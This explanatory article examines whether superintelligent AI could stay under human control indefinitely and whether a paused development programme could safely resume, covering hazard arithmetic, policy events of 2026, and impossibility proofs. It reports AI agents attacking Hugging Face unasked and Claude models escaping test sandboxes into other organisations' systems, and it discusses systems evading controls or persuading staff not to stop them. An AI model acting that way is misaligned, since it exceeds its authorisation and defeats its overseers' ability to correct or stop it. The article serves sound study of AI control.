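# Can superintelligent AI be kept under control indefinitely, and can a paused programme to build it safely resume?

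## What do lasting control and a safe restart mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. No system is superintelligent as of late 2026, but several companies are working towards one, and many scientists, politicians and company executives worry that people could not direct or stop it once it existed. The first question is whether people could keep control of such systems for as long as the systems exist. The second is whether governments or companies that halted the work could later restart it safely. Answering the second question requires some view on the first, because anyone who restarts the work is relying on control to hold afterwards.

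In recent American sources, "superintelligence" may mean any AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), a usage that includes even a tax office's chatbot. In the debate over control, the word keeps its older, much narrower sense.

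### A company whose AI runs its research

Suppose an AI company hands its research over to one of its own models. The model chooses the experiments, writes the code, allocates the computing power and trains the model that will replace it, while the staff read summaries. This is an example of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes an extreme form in which models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to before long.

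Control, in this example, is the staff's lasting ability to direct the research system, correct it and stop it. The ability must last because a switch that works today is not much use if by next year the system's successors run on machines the company does not own, or if nobody left on the staff understands the research well enough to know what needs correcting.

Containment, a narrower term, means preventing harm by limiting what the system can reach or do, for instance by running it on computers with no outside connection. Alignment means making the system pursue the aims its developers intend. A company can have either without the other, since it might securely contain a badly aligned system or build a well-aligned one that nobody can stop any more. Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, wrote in 2023 that the leading companies had in effect bet on alignment alone. They said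 the companies did not expect to control a superintelligence and hoped instead to make it act on human values. Whether people should ever deliberately hand over decisions to AI is a separate dispute.

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems and cannot regain that ability, though some use the phrase less strictly. During a test in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, said in *Statement* that companies "have already lost control of their products". That is fair in the everyday sense, because containment failed and alignment evidently failed too, since the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. But it was not loss of control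 in the strict sense, because the attack ended and OpenAI went on running its own models.

Superior intelligence also does not by definition mean loss of control. Barten and Meindertsma compared a contest with a superintelligence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, whose opponents can expect to lose even though they can't predict his moves. A reader objected that the cleverer side does not always win from a worse starting position, and that even a weak player can beat a top chess program that has lost its queen. Another reader replied that the AI's speed and knowledge would be a huge advantage. The exchange did not settle the dispute, but the first reader was right that greater intelligence does not guarantee a win. A claim that people can't stop a system therefore needs more support than evidence of how capable the system is.

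### Three different claims

People who say superintelligence cannot be controlled may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often has little to do with the others.

People who say that superintelligent AI cannot be kept under control may mean that control is impossible in principle. No arrangement would then keep a company's staff in charge of their research system for good, however clever they were and however long they prepared. Only a general argument could establish this, such as a mathematical proof whose assumptions hold for machines that people can build. Accidents cannot establish it, because a better design might have prevented each one. One lasting success would refute the claim, but that success would take a long time to observe, because control that holds for ten years could still fail in the eleventh.

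The claim that nobody can prove control in advance is much weaker. The company might have a perfectly controllable system but no way to show this beforehand, just as people built sound bridges for centuries before anyone could calculate the loads on them. Theory about how much a checker can establish about an arbitrary program bears on this claim. A proof of control for a restricted kind of system that was still powerful enough to be worth having would count heavily against it.

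Another claim is that control is unlikely with the methods, time pressure and oversight that companies have now. Incidents are direct evidence about this claim. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have made similar disclosures. We can use such incidents to judge how well companies contained their models in 2026, but not whether a better method exists. The claim may stop being true if practice improves.

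Barten and Meindertsma point out that people usually solve problems by trial and error. They fear an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI until it far surpasses people, who might then be unable to recover from a first failure. Incidents with today's models are therefore useful mainly as evidence about a later system that would be too dangerous to test by trial and error. How far that evidence carries over is disputed.

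If control is impossible in principle, then no sound proof of control could exist, and present practice would fail sooner or later. Neither of these weaker claims implies that control is impossible in principle. Someone can believe that companies are on course to lose control and also that careful people with enough time could keep it. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seems to hold roughly this view. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, which presupposes that this is possible.

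### How the risk adds up

Control that is merely good can still fail, so the question of how long it lasts is partly one of arithmetic. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Say that the company's research system carries a hazard of 1 percent a month. Then in any month that begins with the staff in control, there is about a 1 percent chance that they lose it. Add up the hazard over the whole period and call the total H. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

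P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through unharmed, which comes from multiplying together the chances of surviving each small slice of time. Over a year H is 12 × 0.01, or 0.12, and P is about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing to go wrong in April.

State hazard accrues for as long as a system of a given capability exists or is in use. In any month, the research system might find a hole in its network, a thief might copy it, or a tired engineer might grant it a permission it should not have. Step hazard accrues with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. Whether the company waits a week or two years to switch on a successor, doing so will test whether its methods for controlling the old model also work on the new one.

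Halting development therefore stops the step hazard, but the state hazard from systems already in use continues. Spreading the steps out is less clearly beneficial, because waiting adds months of state hazard and helps only if somebody uses the time to make the next step safer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts this test. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control stronger ones. He now finds current models very instructive, and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more pessimistic. Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days before it uses each new leading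 model for research on better ones. If six more generations of models remain before the company can no longer stop its AI, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. In Häggström's calculation, this postpones the disaster without changing its probability. The disagreement is largely about whether delay lowers the step hazard, and two weeks does seem very little time to lower it.

None of these rates is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He is right, and his view fits the formula well enough, because H is a sum of rates that people can lower or allow to rise. But this is not yet a reason to think they will lower them enough.

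### Slowing, pausing and prohibiting

Under a slowdown, development continues at a lower rate. Amodei's "pacing" is a slowdown, since he writes that it does not mean halting model training. The main law he proposes is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. In the running example, the staff would have to keep the new model out of the research department for two or three months. Lifland's group has modelled such a rule on the generous assumptions that it is in force from January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the group's model, the rule would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are highly uncertain.

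A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI that is intended to be temporary. It is called a moratorium when a law or an agreement imposes it. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a hard push for an international deal to slow down. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, he would want development to resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China. A pause can therefore end because diplomacy failed, before the safety problem is solved.

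A conditional prohibition makes the work illegal by default, until somebody meets stated conditions. Barten and Meindertsma proposed that governments forbid the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Development could continue only once regulators were convinced that a model would not risk an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover. To go further, researchers would first have to solve alignment "decisively", and society would have to settle other matters, such as how to combine people's differing values. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 petition, has a similar form.

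A permanent ban has no exit condition. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from a conditional prohibition whose conditions nobody can meet. Aguirre, for example, wants licensing regimes that require companies to guarantee, before development begins, that their systems are controllable and safe. If a guarantee means a proof, and nobody can prove control in advance, no company will ever get a licence. If it means the sort of evidence regulators use to approve aircraft, the standard is high but a company might meet it.

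A restart is safe if the total hazard from that day on, over all later steps and years, is acceptably small, so good behaviour from the first new model is not enough. If control is impossible in principle, no restart towards superintelligence would be safe, and a pause would be an unacknowledged permanent ban. If control is possible but cannot be proved, a restart could be safe, but regulators would have to approve it on incomplete evidence and might be wrong. A pause has the clearest purpose if the problem lies in current practice, because people can change that practice during the pause.

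### Where the debate stood in late 2026

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September 2026. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting slower gains in capability. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

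He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access at once, whatever its rivals did. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was considering slowing down.

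Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading company may well serve that company's interests. This is a reason to put someone else in charge of the slowdown, but it doesn't show that the danger is any lower than Amodei thinks.

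The argument reached the United Nations the following week. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and asked for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They did not ask for a halt, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The next day António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used his last address to the General Assembly to urge leaders to regulate AI, as Slodkowski (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*. Guterres called for "responsible pacing", by Aguirre's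 account, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

Campaigners wanted more than pacing. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) told governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. Aguirre called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement.

The White House instead favoured self-regulation. On 29 September, seventeen days after his essay, Amodei joined Trump and the leaders of five other companies in signing a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed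 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and AI companies also pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including the waiting period. He wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so his case against a pause depends partly on his answer to the control question.

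Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading the second essay. Häggström wants development to stop, and thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei will not adopt the longer waiting periods without assurance that rivals will do the same. Lifland also wants a pause now, but would let development resume if no deal could be reached with China.

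## Do mathematical proofs rule out controlling a superintelligence?

Several papers offer proofs that people cannot control a superintelligence. The best-known argument comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used it to conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. Their theorem is correct, but it concerns every possible program, and a company needs to control only the programs it builds.

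### The containment proof

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping for ever if the predictor answers "halts" and halting if it answers "loops". The predictor would be wrong either way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel, and an author who looks up his own book and then does the reverse. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every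 input.

Alfonseca and colleagues write R for the AI's program and D for its input, the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program in the first case and lets it run in the second. The paper never defines harm in detail, and its proof needs only one action, HarmHumans(), that certainly harms people and finishes in finite time.

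They then construct a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which has two lines:

1. Run program T on input I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm moves on to its second line, which harms people, only if T finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I. If Harm gave the right answer for every program, we could find out whether T halts on I by putting T inside HaltHarm and applying Harm to the result. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved to be impossible. So no program can compute Harm in every case, and Control, which relies on Harm, fails too.

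The argument extends from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, that its input can be anything such a program might receive, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. Its conclusion is that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem for every case.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from harm to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property for all programs, so there is no general test for alignment or superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. But the theorem also rules out a general test for whether a program will ever print the letter X, and programmers often know whether their own programs will.

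### What the theorem leaves open

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can check every program, but people can still verify particular programs. Yampolskiy (2022) thinks that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he accepts in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that they can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it completely. The dispute is about how advanced a program can be and still be verified and controlled in this way.

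The containment paper uses busy beavers as an example. A busy beaver is a program that leaves the most marks on a tape among all programs of its size that eventually halt. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the best five-state machine then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that no one had managed to analyse about 40 others. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved those cases and produced a machine-checked proof that the record could not be beaten. So people could answer a question about particular programs that no algorithm can answer for all programs. But it took them 35 years from the discovery of the record-holder, and a five-state machine is vastly simpler than any AI model.

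A checker can also be safe without always being right. Control, as the paper defines it, must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Suppose the company drops the second requirement. Its checker approves a program only if it has a proof that the program is harmless, and rejects everything else, including many harmless programs. It rejects HaltHarm whenever nobody knows whether T halts. The theorem does not rule out such a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice people must accept an error rate that can be as small as they like but never zero, and these errors could all be false alarms. The checker becomes less useful as it rejects more harmless programs, and one that rejects every program is perfectly safe but useless.

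The added assumption about superintelligence is the weakest part of the argument. An ordinary laptop can also simulate any program that fits in its memory, yet its behaviour can still be restricted. A system that can simulate a harmful program need not act on the result. If it has no harmful operation available, people can know that it will do no harm even though some of its computations are unpredictable. The assumption puts a harmful operation into the machine's language from the start, which is what containment is supposed to prevent. It may still be hard to keep such operations away from a superintelligence, because almost any action could be harmful in some circumstances if the system can write to people or run code on the internet.

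Some critics object that real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them. This is true but offers little reassurance. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and Melo and colleagues point out that checking it would require a much larger computer, which an even larger one would then have to check.

A better reply is that a guard can control a program without predicting what it will do. A guard who watches HaltHarm run does not need to know whether T will ever finish, and only has to block the second line if the program gets there. But the guard must recognise a harmful action in time, which is easy if the action is launching a missile and very hard if it is giving advice whose effects appear ten years later. Computability theory has little bearing on either case.

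Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. People run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, and they are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that computability theory cannot answer whether this confidence could ever extend to a superintelligence. Their paper's title is a good deal stronger than its result. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, make a similar claim, that "perfect alignment" is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general systems. They too rely on the halting problem, and their result again depends heavily on requiring perfection.

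### Systems built to stop

If nobody can check an arbitrary AI after it is built, a company could limit itself to building AIs that it can check, as Melo and colleagues recommend. They would start with a finite set of components that provably have some desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many systems with the property this way. Melo and colleagues most want a guarantee that the system halts.

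Simple neural networks are already guaranteed to halt, because a feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Suppose that a "judge" function returns "true" for every acceptable output. If inputs are L bits long, a checker could in principle run the network on all 2^L of them and pass each output to the judge, so whether the network is aligned with the judge is decidable. This is infeasible in practice, because an input of 300 bits, which is under 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless stock answer, so that the combined system can never issue a rejected output.

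Modern AI agents run in loops. An agent calls a model, acts on the output, and calls the model again with the result. The loop may never end even though each call does, and a judge that examines outputs one at a time may miss their combined effect. The proposed remedy is a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state, from which no input can move it. Melo and colleagues think the bound should be something like 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000, with perhaps 32 final states so that human specialists can study every one.

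They also consider giving the system a reason to stop:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the system maximises U. It therefore assumes that a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified, which a guarantee was supposed to establish.

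Even a reliable counter leaves most of the safety problem unsolved. A system can do great harm before its deadline, and it can start programs on other machines that keep running after it stops. If the research system from the earlier example halts every evening and staff restart it every morning with its notes intact, they have recreated the loop that the counter was meant to prevent. Melo and colleagues say that halting does not guarantee alignment but only makes it decidable, and that deciding it may still not be feasible. They also assume that someone has already written the judge function, and they call writing it the main practical difficulty.

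### The demand for complete control

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader case that control is impossible. He complains that researchers have put great effort into controlling AI without first showing that the problem can be solved, a step he considers standard practice in computer science. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, who says that people use "impossible" to mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is seeking a mathematical proof.

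He distinguishes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them |

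Yampolskiy claims that none of the four provides both safety and control with 100 percent certainty. He offers a paradox against explicit control. If a person orders the AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying, and if it disobeys, it has not done as it was told. The logic is valid, but it shows only that no system or person can carry out every order that can be put into words. An engineer could have the car treat the order as invalid and wait for the next one, and the passenger would still be able to stop it. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes the same paradox to suggest that explicit control is structurally flawed, but an order that nobody needs to give is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

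Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is a philosophical argument. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. Yampolskiy labels present humanity H0 and this improved version H10000000, and argues that serving the second would in effect replace the first. Despite the notation, this is not a proof, because the conclusion depends on a guess about how far people's values would move. He also says that people who have delegated every decision are no longer in control, which is true by definition. He describes implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes, and gives no separate proof that they fail.

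Yampolskiy also appeals to impossibility results from many other fields, and says that solving the control problem would mean several established results are wrong. His first example is control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator must also have enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs the system. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot regulate one.

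The theorems have been proved, but they apply to superintelligence only by analogy. Conant and Ashby's result describes the best possible regulator, and a much cruder one may be enough. A fuse, for example, protects a house without any model of the appliances in it. Ashby also showed that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it would have nothing to respond to if it removed every error. Thermostats have this flaw and still keep houses warm. A real worry is that a superintelligence, unlike an appliance, might try to get round its controls. The theorems don't show whether people could build controls that it couldn't get round, which is an engineering question.

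Yampolskiy quotes another "theorem", that nobody can control all advanced AI everywhere. The argument is that someone could take a provably safe AI, remove the safeguards and distribute the result too widely to recall. This is really a scenario, since it assumes that the person can obtain the program and that nobody prevents the release. It is still useful, because a proof that one company's system is safe does not apply to a modified copy of it.

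Much of the disagreement comes from the standard these authors set. Yampolskiy writes that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Haider defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Nobody controls a car or a nuclear reactor in that sense. A proof that the hazard rate is above zero doesn't show whether it is 1 percent a month or one in a billion, and a decision to build or restart depends heavily on the size of that rate. The proofs also don't show that evolution among AI systems would push the rate upwards, as some people argue. Haider ends by recommending risk management instead of pursuing perfect containment.

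### Can an AI that reasons by proof trust its successor?

Another mathematical difficulty arises when an AI designs its own replacement. Suppose that the company gives its research system a strict rule, which is to take no action unless it can prove that the action is safe. The system then designs a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. Before switching the successor on, it must prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It cannot go through those actions one by one, because a more capable system will find plans that its designer did not foresee. All it knows is that the successor will act only on proofs. It therefore needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If □φ means "this logic contains a proof of φ", it needs

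□φ → φ

for every statement φ about safety that the successor might prove.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks this step. A logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarises this as a proof system being able to trust itself only when it already knows the answer. A logic that could prove the principle for every statement could prove it for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1. So a system under the strict rule cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle. A stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound, so the system could approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, but the logic would then get weaker with every generation.

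Haider uses Löb's theorem to argue that nobody can completely verify a self-improving system, but this conclusion is too strong. The theorem limits what a logic can prove about its own reliability. It does not prevent engineers who have other reasons to trust the logic from checking a proof about a particular successor system.

Later work has found several ways round the obstacle, mostly by weakening the requirement. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that must always accept chocolate and must approve only successors whose own successors will do the same, however long the chain. A version that looks for a proof that the whole chain will behave this way cannot approve its own copy. Payor changes the test so that a successor passes if it accepts chocolate and every successor it approves will have such a proof at the time of approval. The program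 can then approve its copy. Payor calls the solution brittle, and it rejects some harmless variants, including a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists.

Other researchers change the logic itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics for knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Three standard rules, combined with sentences that refer to themselves, are enough to derive Löb's theorem, so any logic that avoids the theorem has to weaken or drop at least one of the rules or restrict those sentences.

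Another approach replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) showed that such a program can have a form of trust in itself. If it is asked how likely a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95 percent likely, it will answer at least about 95 percent, even if it currently thinks the statement unlikely. Self-referring sentences would make an exact version of this rule fail, so the theorem gives the program only approximate knowledge of its later probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) applies the same method to the halting problem. Given an orderly series of programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect them to halt. If none of them halts, it learns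 to stop expecting them to halt within any stated number of steps. It can therefore form accurate beliefs about large classes of programs without solving the general halting problem. But the method does not choose actions, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that is. Eventual accuracy is not enough for a company that has to get its first handover to a successor right.

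In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Their simplest theorem shows that an agent that chooses its entire plan at the start never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But no real system could work out every decision at the start. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they must also assume that its separate choices fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They describe their results as sketches that are far from giving practical advice.

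The Löbian obstacle limits systems that choose their actions by searching for formal proofs, but it no longer looks like a general barrier. Today's leading models are trained neural networks that don't choose actions this way, so Löb's theorem does not prevent them from having safe successors, though none of the work on self-trust shows that they will. Passing on aims reliably is also only desirable if the aims are good, because a badly aligned system that did so would make the problem permanent.

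### Guaranteed safe AI

Researchers could also use mathematics constructively, to prove a system safe before switching it on. According to Melo and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI, and want "provable contracts" and hardware that complies with them. This approach, often called guaranteed safe AI, needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a proof that the system meets the specification.

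Proofs are getting much easier to obtain. Engineers have long used formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, for narrow and critical jobs such as train scheduling, and AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs. A proof checker is a fairly small program that checks each step of a proof without needing any insight into why the proof works. If the checker works and every step is valid, people can rely on a proof from an AI they do not trust, however clever it is and whatever its goals are. Proof checking is therefore one of the few tasks in which a large gap in intelligence need not put people at a disadvantage.

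The checker cannot verify that the statement being proved is the right one. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem's statement means, but "the research system will never harm anyone" has no accepted mathematical form. Narrower statements are more promising. Engineers might prove that every processor in the building halts within one second when the staff send a stop signal. That proof would be valuable, but it would not cover a copy of the system running in another building, or an employee whom the system had persuaded not to send the signal. To cover the employee, the specification would need a mathematical model of how people respond to persuasion, and the proof would be only as good as the model. This is the same gap as the missing judge function in the work on halting.

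Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification can help at all with superintelligence. They say it works for restricted programs and inputs, but the problems people most want solved, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, need a machine that takes in the state of the world. This is a strong objection to trying to prove everything about such a machine, but a much weaker one to leaving the machine itself unverified and accepting only certain products from it, such as mathematical theorems, or software that comes with a proof that it meets a human-written specification. Those products could be extremely valuable. However, a company that accepted this restriction would have less to sell than a rival whose system could act freely in the world, so companies might not keep to it unless governments made them.

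Before a paused programme resumed, regulators could therefore reasonably demand proofs for some parts of a system, such as its stop mechanism, permissions and network boundary, and new proofs for each successor. They would need other evidence, including tests, for the rest. If they demanded a proof that the whole system would remain under control, they would first have to define that mathematically, and nobody has yet done so for a system that acts freely among people.

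## What would it take for control to last without end?

Regulators who accept tests and partial proofs instead of certainty accept some chance of failure every year. Whether control can then last depends on how that chance changes over time.

### A finite total hazard

The formula exp(−H) for the chance of getting through a period unharmed extends to control without end if the period grows without limit. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, then

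chance of never losing control = exp(−∫₀^∞ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over all future time. The chance of never losing control is above zero if that total is finite, and zero if it grows without limit.

Any constant hazard, however small, fails this test. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to H = 1 over 1,000 years, which leaves about a 37 percent chance that people are still in control. After 5,000 years the chance is under 1 percent.

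Now suppose the hazard starts ten times higher, at 1 percent a year, but halves every ten years because engineers keep finding and fixing flaws. The hazard summed over all time is 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.14, which leaves an 87 percent chance that control lasts for ever. Half of the danger falls in the first ten years. If progress stalled after 50 years, however, the hazard would stay at about 0.03 percent a year, and control would again be certain to fail eventually, after an average of about 3,200 more years.

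A hazard can even fall for ever and still fail the test. If it is 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, but extremely slowly. The chance of still having control after a million years is again about 87 percent, and it takes nearly 10^30 years to drop to a half. Nobody needs control to last that long, so in practice people need a small total over whatever period they care about. Even this is demanding, because a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years requires an average hazard of about one in ten million a year, and the oldest human institutions have lasted only a couple of thousand years.

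### Fifty generations

Each new model brings a new risk of losing control. Suppose each successor to the company's research system is 99 percent likely to stay under control. The chance that 50 successors in a row do so is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. At one successor every three months, the company would go through 50 in 12.5 years.

This calculation is right if 99 percent is the chance that a generation stays under control given that all the earlier ones did. But people are more likely to get such a figure by judging one generation alone. Multiplying the figure for all 50 generations together then assumes that the generations are independent, and they probably aren't, because the company would use much the same methods and staff on each.

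The long run can look better if every generation is controlled by the same method. Suppose the company's method has an even chance of being sound, in which case it never fails, and otherwise is flawed and fails with 2 percent of generations. Any one generation, judged at the start, is still 99 percent likely to stay under control. But the chance that 50 in a row do is now about 68 percent, and it never drops below 50 percent however many follow. Each success is also some evidence that the method is sound.

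Dependence between generations can also make lasting control much less likely. If each model helps to check its successor, a flaw that one model hides may pass to all the later ones, and the checks may get weaker as the models get harder to understand. If the first step carries a 1 percent risk and each later step is 5 percent riskier than the one before, the chance of keeping control through 50 generations is about 12 percent. If each step is instead 5 percent safer, the chance never falls below about 82 percent, however many generations there are. The trend in risk matters more here than the starting figure, and a company that has controlled two or three generations knows very little about that trend.

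Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies whether a system could keep improving itself forever at a finite total risk. A gate accepts or rejects each change the system proposes to itself. If δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts the nth change when that change is unsafe, the sum of all the δₙ must be finite. The product of the chances of avoiding an error, (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…, then stays above zero. Scrivens also requires the gate to accept safe changes without limit, which rules out a gate that rejects everything.

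Many gates cannot do both. A classifier is a program that labels changes safe or unsafe by their measurable features. Since some unsafe changes look just like safe ones, a stricter classifier also rejects more safe ones. Scrivens proves that the share of safe changes it accepts is at most C × δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. If the company tightens the gate at the rates Scrivens thinks realistic, with δₙ falling at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, the system eventually stops improving. Some slower schedules escape this result, but they do not help much over any realistic period. In Scrivens's worked example, the δₙ may add up to no more than 1 over a million proposed changes. The best possible classifier would accept about 87 safe changes out of a million, while a gate that requires proof would accept about 500,000.

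A gate that accepts only what it can prove safe has δₙ = 0. Scrivens's version proves that a small enough change cannot move a system out of a region already known to be safe. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted about 35 percent of safe changes and no unsafe ones. However, the guarantee relied on estimates of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to a change. Like other proofs of safety, it also requires someone to have defined what counts as safe.

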